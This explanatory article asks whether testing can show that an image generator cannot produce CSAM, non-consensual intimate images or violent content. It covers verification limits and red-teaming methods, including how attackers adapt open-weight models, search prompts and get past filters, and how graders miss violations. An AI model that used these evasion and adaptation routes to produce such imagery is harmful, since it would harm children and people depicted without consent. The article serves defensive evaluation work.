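# Can testing before release show that an image generator cannot produce prohibited content?

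## What is being claimed when a developer says an image generator cannot produce something?

An image generator is an AI model, or a product built on one, that makes or edits pictures from a written description or other pictures. Some people use image generators to make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent, and governments have begun to ask developers to rule this out before release. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced legislation on 12 November 2025 to ensure that AI "cannot be exploited" to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under the legislation, AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds CSAM online and works to remove it, could become authorised testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) described the aim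 as testing AI tools "to make sure they cannot create" such images.

The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the foundation recorded more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Parliament has since enacted a legal defence for authorised testing, but it is not yet in operation.

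The claim that an image generator cannot produce something is hard to establish by testing, because it covers every request people might make and every change they might make to the generator, while a test covers only what somebody tried. People also use "cannot" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

### How a generator makes a picture

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, write image generation as x = M(p, z). The model M, a trained network, takes the user's text prompt p and a long list of random numbers z, usually called noise, and produces a picture x. They study a common design called a diffusion model, in which one part of the network turns the prompt into numbers. A second part starts from the noise and removes it step by step, guided by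 those numbers, until something like a picture remains, and a third part converts the result into pixels. What the network does at each step depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training from a very large collection of captioned images.

The noise matters for testing because the same prompt with fresh noise gives a different picture. A prompt that has produced ten harmless images may still produce a prohibited one on the eleventh attempt. A tester who has tried a prompt once has seen only one of the many images it can produce.

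The other is that the weights are not a library of stored pictures. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in eyeglasses. The models could then draw blondes wearing eyeglasses, a combination absent from the training data. This ability to combine things seen only apart, concept composition, means that nobody can read a model's capabilities off a list of its training images. (A capability, in this context, is anything a model can be made to produce by some input or modification, whether or not it does so in ordinary use.)

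Some generators don't start from noise. OpenAI (2025) described its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and the image generation in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that the model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before. Chance usually affects the result here too, because the model picks each piece from a range of likely ones. Outsiders may not know which kind they are testing. For example, OpenAI declined to say how its Images 2.0 works, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

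### The model and the system around it

Most people use an image model only as part of a system that also includes filters, an interface, account rules and whatever monitoring the company does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives a fairly typical account of the filters. A language model checks each request before the image model receives it. A separate monitor examines the text and any uploaded picture, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. A prohibited image reaches the user only if all of these checks miss it.

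A test result can describe the whole system or the model alone. OpenAI ran prompts written to provoke violations through the whole system. With one of its two new models, 10.4% of the sexual prompts returned a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended with an unsafe picture being shown. These figures don't measure what the model would have produced with the safeguards switched off, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures and others might not have.

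Whether anybody can switch the checks off depends on who holds the weights. A closed-weight model stays on its owner's computers, and people use it only through the owner's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and change it. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a survey led from the UK's AI Security Institute, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out that the owner of a closed model can watch for malicious prompts and block illegal outputs, while the developer of an open model can no longer monitor it once it has been downloaded. Kale and colleagues go further and call content moderation "not feasible" for open deployments.

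People usually change a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen images. The result can be an adaptor (often called a LoRA), a small add-on file that people can share separately from the model. The line between open and closed models is slightly blurred because some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, which lets customers modify a model without holding its weights.

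### What counts as prohibited

A claim that a generator cannot produce a kind of content must also define that content, and the main kinds of prohibited content are defined by quite different facts.

Whether an image is CSAM depends centrally on age, but an invented person has no date of birth, so whoever judges a synthetic image has to go by how old the figure looks. In England and Wales, as Mai and colleagues explain, the law also distinguishes photorealistic images from cartoons or drawings, which fall under a separate statute with a different threshold. United States federal law covers a wholly synthetic image only under certain conditions, one of which is that the image is obscene. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and partly on whether the work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, so a tester cannot measure it from the pixels. An image that is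 criminal in one country may also be lawful in another.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. The image itself doesn't show whether the person consented. An image that a woman commissioned of herself and one that a former partner made without her consent could be identical, yet only the second would be NCII. Identity is also hard to judge, and Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how close a likeness must be before a person counts as identifiable. The likeness may come from a photograph of a real person that somebody edits, or a face the generator invents may resemble a real one by accident. A developer can therefore test whether a generator will undress the person in an uploaded photograph, but a filter that sees only the photograph and the request cannot check whether that person agreed.

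Companies also ban some content by policy, and much of it is lawful. Graphic violence is the standard example. OpenAI's rules bar erotica and extreme violence except in some educational, historical, artistic or news settings, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). A picture of a battlefield wound may therefore be acceptable in a history lesson and a violation elsewhere. Whether it is prohibited depends on the context, and the generator may have very little information about that.

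Even a simple-sounding definition can hide a disputed choice. In October 2026 the Guardian asked several chatbots to edit an AI-generated picture of a woman wearing a hijab. As SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts, ChatGPT and Grok both removed the hijab but refused to remove a dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the first edit changes a head covering and the second exposes the body. Many women who wear the hijab would regard the first edit as exposure too. A developer that draws the line at bare skin could report a perfect score on "does not undress people" that these women would have good grounds to dispute.

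### Three meanings of "cannot"

Suppose that the definition is settled. A developer who says that a generator cannot produce the content may still mean any of the following:

- (a) No input and no modification will ever yield it.
- (b) No attacker with a stated budget of time, money, skill and access will obtain it.
- (c) It appears in ordinary use at less than a stated rate.

Claim (a) is what "cannot" means in ordinary English. Creţu and colleagues begin with a corresponding ideal, that a model is secure only if an adversary fails with every possible way of prompting it and every possible way of adapting it. They conclude that nobody can currently establish this, by proof or by test. If "no modification" is taken literally, (a) is also false of every generator, because a person who holds the weights could in principle overwrite all of them and end up with a different model. To make (a)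 sensible, a developer has to say how much modification counts. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a defence for an open-weight model should aim to make successful adaptation about as laborious as training a new model from scratch. This is a reasonable target, but it is a statement about an attacker's budget, which makes it a form of (b).

For (b), they offer an inequality. Let t₁ be the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time needed to generate and check one image, and Q the query number, which is the number of attempts a given attacker needs to obtain at least one prohibited image with a stated probability, usually 95%. The model withstands that attacker if t₁ + t₂ × Q is at least as long as a period the developer chose in advance. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and Q is the smallest n that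 makes this at least 95%.

If an attacker never adapts, spends ten seconds on each image and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success per attempt, Q is 299 and the attacker needs about 50 minutes. Creţu and colleagues mention 20 years as a period that a developer might choose. To hold out that long against the same attacker, the success rate would have to be roughly one in 21 million. This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the defence, since real attackers learn from their failures and can run many attempts at once. A claim of type (b) is therefore only as informative as its description of the attacker, and it is not very informative if it omits the attacker's budget.

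Claim (c) concerns what happens when ordinary people use the product, and it has to be stated as a rate per image, per request or per user. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of its image tools at 4 billion pictures a week. At that volume, one violation per million images would mean 4,000 violations a week. A company might accept this for pictures that are somewhat too bloody, but it is much harder to accept for CSAM, where every image may be a crime and may harm a particular child. The rate depends on the users and the interface as well as the model, and it can change quickly, as it seems to have done when xAI added one-click editing to Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that the chatbot then produced some 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

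Jess Phillips, the UK safeguarding minister, said that legitimate tools "cannot be manipulated" into making abuse images. Manipulation implies a deliberate attempt, so (c) would not be enough, and on its face her statement is (a). But elsewhere in the same announcement, the UK government wrote that the measure "aims to make such actions more difficult", which is a much weaker promise, equivalent to (b) with no budget specified.

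In practice, a service can meet (c) and still fail (b). OpenAI reported that 0.64% of its hostile prompts for graphic violence in ChatGPT Images 2.5 ended with an unsafe picture from one of the two models, and it warned that such prompts are not representative of ordinary traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary request in 10,000 resembles them and the rest are harmless. Fewer than one request in a million would then end in a violation, and the service would meet a version of (c) that many people would find reassuring. But a person who kept sending hostile prompts, with the same success rate each time, would need only 467 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one prohibited picture. At ten seconds an attempt, this would take less than an hour and a half. Unless the company noticed and closed the account, the service would fail (b) for any attacker willing to spend that long.

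The difference between (b) and (a) matters once weights become public. A company might run its generator only as a service, with good filters, a limit on attempts and quick suspension of suspicious accounts. If skilled testers use their whole budget and obtain no prohibited content, (b) holds for attackers like them. If the company then publishes the weights, its account rules and monitoring no longer apply, and anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters and fine-tune it. Claim (a) was false all along, but no outsider could exploit that while the weights were private. Careful selection of the training images might not have made (a) true either. Using a harmless stand-in for the prohibited content, Creţu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can put a concept back into a model even when its developer had removed every example before training.

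## Can the absence of a capability be proved?

Nobody can currently prove that a general-purpose image generator cannot produce prohibited content. Proofs are possible for much narrower products, where the set of pictures a product can return is small or simple enough for people or ordinary software to check completely. The security game, which Creţu and colleagues borrow from cryptography, is the easiest way to state what a proof for a general-purpose generator would have to establish.

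### The security game

A security game is an imaginary contest between an attacker and a developer, with fixed rules and a definite winner. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker adapts the model M by some procedure T, which gives a model M′ = T(M). The procedure may be fine-tuning, or it may leave the model exactly as it was.
2. The attacker draws a prompt p and starting noise z from a strategy (P, Z), a rule that fixes how likely each prompt and each noise is to come up.
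3. The model M′ generates an image x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L assigns a label to the image. The attacker wins if it is the label the attacker wanted.

How much the attacker can control depends on their access. A customer of a closed-weight service can choose the prompts but usually can't change the model or choose the noise. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do all three.

Besides whether a picture is prohibited, the labelling function L can record whether it is photorealistic or contains the likeness of a particular person, since an attacker may want these features. Each added requirement makes wins rarer, so a developer who counts only sharp, photorealistic images as wins will report a safer model than one who counts everything the law forbids, even if both looked at the same pictures.

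The success rate r is the attacker's chance of winning a single round, and the query number Q is the number of rounds needed for a 95% chance of winning at least once. When r is small, Q is very close to 3/r. An attacker who wins one round in a thousand needs about 3,000 rounds to reach that 95% chance.

The model withstands this attacker if adapting it and making Q attempts together take at least as long as the period the developer chose in advance (t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max).

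Every quantity on the left of that inequality is specific to one attacker, but saying that a capability is absent means that L never returns the prohibited label for any possible attacker, whatever the adaptation, prompt and noise. One round won by an attacker refutes this claim, and rounds that attackers lose prove it only if they cover every case.

### Trying every input

Creţu and colleagues consider two ways to show that an image generator cannot produce prohibited content, formal proof and exhaustive testing, and reject both. They write that current theory about what text-to-image models can do is "not mature enough" for a proof, an objection that better theory could remove. They also object that exhaustive testing would require running every combination of prompt and noise, which is unlikely to change.

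The early Stable Diffusion models, a widely used open-weight family, accept far too many prompts to test them all. A prompt can contain up to 75 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 49,408. This allows roughly 10³⁵² different prompts. A billion machines each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶.

The output also depends on the random noise from which the model starts. For a standard picture of 512 by 512 pixels, these models start from 16,384 random numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁴⁹³² starting points for every prompt. Testing them all would still cover only the model as released. To rule out prohibited content after fine-tuning as well, a tester would have to repeat the tests for every set of images that somebody might use to fine-tune the model.

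A tester can safely skip a prompt only with a guarantee that the model will treat it like the ones already tried. Most of these prompts are probably gibberish or trivial variants of one another, but they need the guarantee too, because the model draws something even in response to gibberish. The guarantee would have to come from the missing theory. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a paper on verifying language models, states a general lower bound: a verifier that only submits inputs and reads outputs must, in the worst case, try every possible input. If one input remains untried, two models could agree on everything tested and differ on that one.

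Autoregressive generators build a picture piece by piece, and at each step they normally give every possible next piece some probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely pieces, any picture that the pieces can form has some chance of appearing. It is therefore false to say that such a generator cannot produce a prohibited picture, and the most that anyone could prove is that the probability is very low.

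### Proving things about a neural network

A developer has the model's weights, so it can analyze the network directly as well as test its outputs. Formal verification uses the weights to prove that a network has some property for every input in a chosen region, whereas a test checks one input at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading tools do this. A tool takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the result. If every value in the final range satisfies the property, that one calculation proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

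But the ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The answer is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only ranges finds that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, but it doesn't track how they are related, so it puts the answer between −4 and 4. The error can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this cruder method for part of a calculation, the bounds were off by less than 6 for a small four-layer network and by almost 800 for a six-layer one. For an image generator, a bound that loose would allow each pixel to be anything from black to white.

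Better methods keep track of the relations between values. They also split the input region into pieces and check each one separately, which always gives an answer eventually. But the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so as far as anyone knows, the computation required can grow exponentially with the network's size in the worst case.

An annual competition shows well what the tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million weights. The competition also included image generators with up to 68 million weights. These draw the view from a car with another vehicle some distance ahead, in pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Each generator takes five numbers as input, one for the distance wanted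 and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools had to prove that, for small ranges of the five inputs, this estimate stays close to the distance requested.

The main network in the first Stable Diffusion models has about 860 million weights, roughly six times as many as the largest network in the competition. It may be possible to close that gap, but the gap in inputs is far wider. Five numbers confined to small ranges allow far fewer inputs than every possible prompt combined with 16,384 numbers of noise. A diffusion model also runs its main network many times to make one picture, so any looseness in the bounds can build up over many more layers.

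*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same image generators at the same sizes, so this benchmark did not grow in a year. This is weak evidence that the field has stopped advancing, because the organisers deliberately reuse benchmarks. The tool that came a close second in 2026 was written in just two months with an AI coding agent. If AI systems take over much of this work, the limits on network size could rise considerably.

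Certified robustness is a more modest goal that researchers have pursued for longer. A certified classifier comes with a proof that small changes to a given picture cannot change its answer. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly. For 66% of the test photographs, there was also a proof that changing each pixel by up to two brightness steps, on a scale from 0 to 255, would not alter the correct answer. When a network had to withstand changes of up to eight steps, the share with a proof was about 35%. These are among the best results available, but the pictures are tiny and each proof covers only small changes to one of them.

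On larger models, researchers certify only parts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of what can be proved about a language model's inner workings, covers GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, but only one early layer at a time and on a handful of samples. Fine-tuning an open-weight model changes its weights, and researchers have extended certification from changes in the input to changes in the weights. But according to *Cert-LAS* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a text-to-image model, they designed these methods for small classifiers, and the methods do not carry over directly to diffusion models. Such a guarantee would also hold only up to a stated amount of change, and anyone with the weights can change them more. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sees "significant potential" in formal verification for neural networks but lists as obstacles its poor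 scalability, the computation it requires and the limited range of operations it supports.

The verification tools also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues see making the tools output proofs that others could check as a longer-term goal. A regulator given a verifier's certificate today would partly be trusting that its programmers had written it correctly.

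### A property that nobody can write down

Even without these limits of scale, a verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. The competition's tools take properties as inequalities between a network's input and output numbers. "The answer stays the same" is easy to express in this form because it compares the network's own answers, so nobody has to define a dog to prove that a picture of a dog keeps its label. But "the image is not CSAM" requires a rule that sorts every possible grid of pixels into prohibited and permitted, and no such rule exists.

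In the security game this rule is the labelling function L. Creţu and colleagues found L extremely hard to implement even for a harmless stand-in, because their human raters did not always agree, and they suggest that whether an image is CSAM "might not even be decidable" in absolute terms. They propose aiming instead to stop images that offenders would find useful. This may be a better goal for prevention, but it makes a proof harder, because what offenders find useful is less exactly defined than what the law prohibits. NCII poses a deeper problem, because the game assumes that L can be determined from the image x alone, and an image does not show whether the person depicted consented.

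Some diffusion models can be formally certified. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes diffusion models that its authors believe are the first to be certified against requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must or must not happen over time. These models produced plans, and rules about plans can be stated exactly. Even so, the method was difficult to scale for diffusion models.

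Developers can get around the missing definition by using another AI model to classify images. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks ways of specifying safety by how formal they are, and it places specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI near the bottom. *SPOT* (2026), a method for making text-to-image generation safer, works in roughly this way. It rewrites risky prompts, generates a picture, and then "verifies" the picture using a model that interprets images. This may well be a useful safeguard, but it provides a second opinion on the picture rather than proof.

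One could, in principle, go further and try to prove that the second model would flag none of the images the generator could draw. This property can at least be stated, and the benchmark with the cars has the same structure. But the theorem would hold even for a generator that makes prohibited images, if the second model misses images of that kind. And because the theorem covers every possible image, a single beach scene that the second model mistook for prohibited content would make it false, even if the generator were harmless. The attempted proof would therefore probably fail for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

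### Where a proof is possible

A developer who cannot define the prohibited content exactly can still rule it out by proving a stronger claim that is easy to define. For example, anyone who reads the code of a program that turns a table of numbers into a bar chart can see that it produces only bar charts. The program therefore cannot produce intimate images, because every reasonable definition of an intimate image excludes bar charts.

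The same logic works for pictures of any subject if there are finitely many and people have looked at all of them. Imagine a greeting-card app whose developer chooses 1,000 prompts, generates 50 pictures from each, has people review all 50,000, throws out every doubtful one and stores the rest. The customer types a request and the app returns the closest stored picture. The developer then has to prove only that every picture the app displays is on the approved list, which is a claim about ordinary software. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites successful proofs of this kind for two much more complex programs, the CompCert compiler and seL4, the core of an operating system.

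The reviewers can still make mistakes, but a vague definition is much less of a problem here because they can reject anything near the boundary and lose only a few harmless pictures. The work is also feasible. At ten seconds a picture, one person could review a million in about 2,800 hours, somewhat more than a year and a half of full-time work.

A critic could object that this is a searchable picture library and no longer an image generator, and that seems right. People value image generators because they draw things nobody has drawn before, and nobody has reviewed those pictures. The guarantee also covers only the app, so if the model's weights leaked, it would not apply to what other people could make with them.

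An image service that is more restricted than a general-purpose generator, but less restricted than a picture library, can offer partial guarantees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that it is worth securing whatever parts of a system can be formally defined, and that AI coding agents may make this easy enough to do widely. A developer could prove that every picture passes through the output filter before reaching a user, but not that the filter recognises prohibited content. A developer could also prove that the service accepts no uploaded photographs. This would prevent users from making NCII by undressing the person in an uploaded picture, which is a common method, but they could still ask for a celebrity by name.

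Verifying a prompt filter gives only a limited guarantee about the requests it will screen. The competition included text filters of about 4,000 weights each, and the researchers who proposed them suggest that verified models could screen requests to larger systems. But a much larger, unverified language model first converts each sentence into the short list of numbers that the filter takes as input. The proof covers only regions drawn around rewordings of sentences already in the dataset. A request phrased in a new way may fall outside all of those regions, where the proof does not apply.

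Creţu and colleagues recount that an earlier team left people out of the training data altogether and could not get the resulting model to draw anybody, clothed or not. A series of failed prompts doesn't prove that the model was incapable of drawing people, however, and the model was far less general than the ones people use.

### Attackers cannot try everything either

The case against exhaustive testing seems to apply to attackers too, since they cannot search 10³⁵² prompts either, and a prohibited image that nobody ever finds does no harm. Creţu and colleagues accept this, so their criterion includes a time limit. The limit is sensible, but it replaces claim (a), that nothing will ever yield the content, with claim (b), that no attacker with a stated budget will obtain it.

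How reassuring (b) is depends on the numbers. Suppose that an attacker wins one round in a million and needs five seconds to generate and check each image. Then Q is about 3 million, and the search takes 173 days on one machine, long enough that most people would give up. On a hundred machines it takes less than two days. Both searches use about 4,200 machine-hours, which would cost about $4,200 if a machine rents for a dollar an hour. A limit stated in days or years is therefore somewhat misleading, since an attacker can finish sooner by renting more machines without paying more in total. Machine-hours or money would be a better measure.

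Creţu and colleagues also warn against assuming that an attacker would give up as soon as an ordinary user. People who seek CSAM are already breaking the law, may pool their resources, and may regard several days of computing as less risky than obtaining existing material from others. Making 3 million attempts would be much harder against a closed service, because the company can limit and close accounts. An advantage of (b) is that a developer can count such measures as part of the defence, provided they work.

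Another problem with relying on r is that it averages over everything the attacker might try. One model might produce prohibited content one time in a million for every prompt, while another does so every time for one prompt in a million. Both models have the same r and the same Q for an attacker who picks prompts at random. But in the second model, whoever finds the working prompt can share it, and Q is then 1 for anyone who receives it. A developer who has measured only r cannot tell which of the two models they are about to release.

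Adaptation can make the calculation irrelevant. According to Creţu and colleagues, existing adaptation methods take under an hour on hardware that is cheap to rent. If an hour of adaptation raised the success rate from one in a million to one in ten, Q would fall to 29, and at five seconds an image, generation would add about two and a half minutes to that hour. For an open-weight model, reporting only the 173 days is therefore inadequate, because that figure assumes the attacker does not adapt the model.

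Cryptographers routinely rely on claims of type (b). Nobody has proved that the common ciphers are unbreakable, yet people trust them to protect their bank accounts. But a cryptographer can make a key longer, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. An image generator has no known setting that multiplies the attacker's work in this way. Its developer cannot derive r from the model's design and can learn it only by attacking the model and counting the successes.

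## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce what it should not. Red teams find real failures, but the attack success rates they report are much less reliable, because they depend heavily on who judges the images and cover only the attacks the teams tried.

### How an exercise runs

A red team first chooses categories of content, such as nudity or graphic violence, and writes down what counts as a violation in each. It then collects prompts and runs each one, usually several times. A person or a program decides which pictures are prohibited. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a prohibited picture. The developer retrains the model or adjusts a filter to fix the failures found in testing, and the team tests again.

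OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes one such exercise. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts meant to break its rules in every category it tracks. It let the model finish each picture and then checked whether each filter would have stopped it, so the results measure the model separately from its filters. An automated grader counted 685 of the pictures (22.0%) as violations. The prompt filter would have caught 529 of these and the image filter 598. Together they would have caught 658, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

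OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. Only 6.7% of those pictures were violations, because OpenAI had trained this mode to turn hostile requests into safe pictures. But the filters caught just 87.5% of those violations, compared with 96.1% in the ordinary mode. The final scores were almost identical, at 99.2% safe for the thinking mode and 99.1% for the ordinary mode. Those scores alone don't show that the thinking mode depends more on the model's training and that its filters miss a larger share of violations. If an attacker got around that training and pushed violations back up to 22%, the same filters would let through violations amounting to about 2.8% of all pictures, three times as many as before.

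The thinking mode also produced so few violations at first that OpenAI had to rerun the same prompts, for 6,944 attempts in all, to measure the filters properly. In general, the fewer violations a model produces, the less material a red team has for testing the safeguards around it.

All of these figures depend on the grader. OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements for each picture, which reduces random errors but doesn't help if the grader misapplies a rule the same way every time. OpenAI does not report how often the grader agrees with people, and any prohibited picture that the grader wrongly passes is counted as safe. If the grader missed one violation in ten, there were about 76 more violations than it counted. In the worst case, the filters would have missed the same 76, and users would have seen 103 prohibited pictures instead of 27.

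### Prompts from people and from machines

For its earlier GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI drew test prompts from outside testers working by hand, automated red-teaming and scenarios based on real use. Combining these sources is sensible because people and programs tend to fail in different ways.

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) started from a public contest in which people around the world submitted harmless-looking prompts that had produced unsafe pictures. Such prompts are realistic and often inventive, but a contest's coverage depends on what entrants choose to send. Only 3,748 of the 6,105 entries were distinct, and sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones eight to one. Programs can write far more prompts, but once an automated search finds one that works, it often keeps producing variants of it.

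The mixed method took 250 human prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual and violent content) and had four language models write variations, guided by an analysis of why the originals had worked. This turned 1,000 prompts into 27,650, short of 28,000 because the language models refused some requests. Quaye and colleagues ran the new prompts on five image generators, producing more than 138,000 images. The new prompts succeeded about as often as the human originals.

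The gain was in coverage, from 58 different places in the original prompts to 535 in the expanded set. Quaye and colleagues also report that Shannon entropy, which accounts for how evenly the prompts are spread over the places, rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits. This is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. By this measure, coverage grew between four and five times, compared with ninefold by the raw count. Some growth was to be expected, because the new set is nearly 28 times as large and the researchers had asked for some variations to change the location. Covering more places should help expose stereotypes about particular countries, but it is less clear that it helps find new ways to produce, say, intimate images.

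The success rates are harder to interpret. For the same pictures, three automatic judges gave average success rates of 31%, 36% and 12%. Part of the spread is because the judges detect somewhat different things. But two of them mainly detect nudity and sexual content, and only a quarter of the original prompts were sexual, so a fair number of their detections may have been false. The generators were also old (DALL-E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion), so we can't infer much about a current service from any of the three figures.

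### People disagree about the pictures

When an automatic judge is unreliable, people can rate the pictures instead. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) had coworkers at the company White Circle rate about 1,300 pictures, most of them from commercial generators such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The raters labelled each picture "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit", and only "explicit" counted as a success for the attacker.

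The study measured agreement among the raters with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and E is the share that would agree if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if raters label 80% of pictures acceptable and 20% violations, random labels would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the raters actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5.

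For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57. It was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. In the example above, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that raters agree about 76% of the time when they would agree 68% of the time by chance. A success rate for hateful images therefore depends a good deal on who did the rating, and no program can match a correct answer that people do not agree on.

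A second set of human ratings looks much more consistent. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three standard releases of open-weight models and two versions fine-tuned by hobbyists, all with the external filters switched off. The prompts were openly harmful ones in five categories, plus ordinary news captions as a control. Eight people rated 1,500 pictures, 250 for each kind of prompt, and each picture received at least four ratings. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was about 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, and just above 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes.

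The two teams used different scales, and the eight raters shared a Greek cultural background, which may have made agreement easier. But the pictures are probably the main reason for the gap. Given a blatant request, a model without filters often draws a blatant picture, which raters can easily agree on. A well-guarded commercial service blocks the blatant pictures, so those that get through are more likely to be borderline. If this is right, judging becomes harder as safeguards improve, and human agreement measured on an unfiltered model is a poor guide to agreement on a filtered one.

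Even when raters agree on what a picture shows, someone has to decide how severe the harm must be to count. The table shows, for three possible cut-offs, the share of pictures in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues that contained the requested kind of harm.

| Prompts asking for | Mild or worse | Moderate or worse | Extreme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 46.8% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 6.0% |
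| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 4.4% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 15.7% |

The headline figures use the loosest cut-off. A developer who used the strictest could report 6% for sexual content instead of 48% from the same pictures. Counting only realistic pictures would lower the figures further. Raters found 30.9% of the harmful pictures from the most realistic of the five models clearly realistic, and only 1.7% of those from another model.

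Prompts about one kind of prohibited content can also produce another. Prompts about self-harm produced violent pictures 72% of the time, twice as often as they produced pictures that raters classed as self-harm. A red team that checks each picture only for the kind of content it asked for would miss many violations of other rules.

### Programs miss violations and raise false alarms

People cannot rate hundreds of thousands of pictures, so most large tests use a program to identify violations. The program's recall is the share of true violations it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged pictures that are true violations. The measured success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so low recall makes a generator look safer than it is and low precision makes it look more dangerous.

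Kharlapenko and colleagues checked four automatic judges common in earlier research against their human labels. They also checked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, given strict written criteria. The next table applies their results for nudity on DALL·E 3 to an imaginary test of 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are violations, so a perfect judge would report 10%.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Violations caught | False alarms | Reported success rate |
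|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8% | 67% | 8 | 4 | 1.2% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 11% | 25% | 11 | 33 | 4.4% |
| Q16-CLIP | 57% | 27% | 57 | 154 | 21.1% |
| InternVL2 | 79% | 35% | 79 | 147 | 22.6% |
| Gemini with written criteria | 70% | 67% | 70 | 34 | 10.4% |

A developer would conclude that the generator almost never fails if they used NudeNet, but that it fails more than a fifth of the time if they used InternVL2. NudeNet caught 24% of the violations from GPT-Image-2 but only 5% of those from Nano Banana 2, so calibrating a judge on one generator does not show how well it works on another.

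Gemini's reported rate in the table is nearly right, but only because its 30 missed violations and 34 false alarms happen to almost cancel out. They would no longer do so if violations became rarer. Suppose the generator improves until only 10 pictures in 1,000 are violations, and Gemini misjudges harmless pictures as often as before. It would then catch 7 violations and raise about 38 false alarms. Its reported rate would be 4.5% when the true rate is 1%, and roughly five in six of the pictures it flagged would be harmless.

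Having people review the roughly 45 pictures that the judge flagged takes little work and removes most of the false alarms. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this for their main results. However, this review cannot find violations that the judge missed, because reviewers never see those pictures. To learn about them, a team has to have people review a random sample of the pictures that the judge passed. Without such a sample, nobody can say how high the true violation rate could be despite a clean result.

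Weak judges do more damage when they also steer an automated search, because the search learns to produce whatever triggers the judge, which may be harmless. Kharlapenko and colleagues re-examined one automated attack whose own judge had recorded success on 55 of 75 prompts, and the better judge confirmed only 5. In another attack, the reported success rate fell from 100% to zero. The target's developer would have learned almost nothing from these runs about the model's real weaknesses, and might have spent weeks trying to block images that broke no rule.

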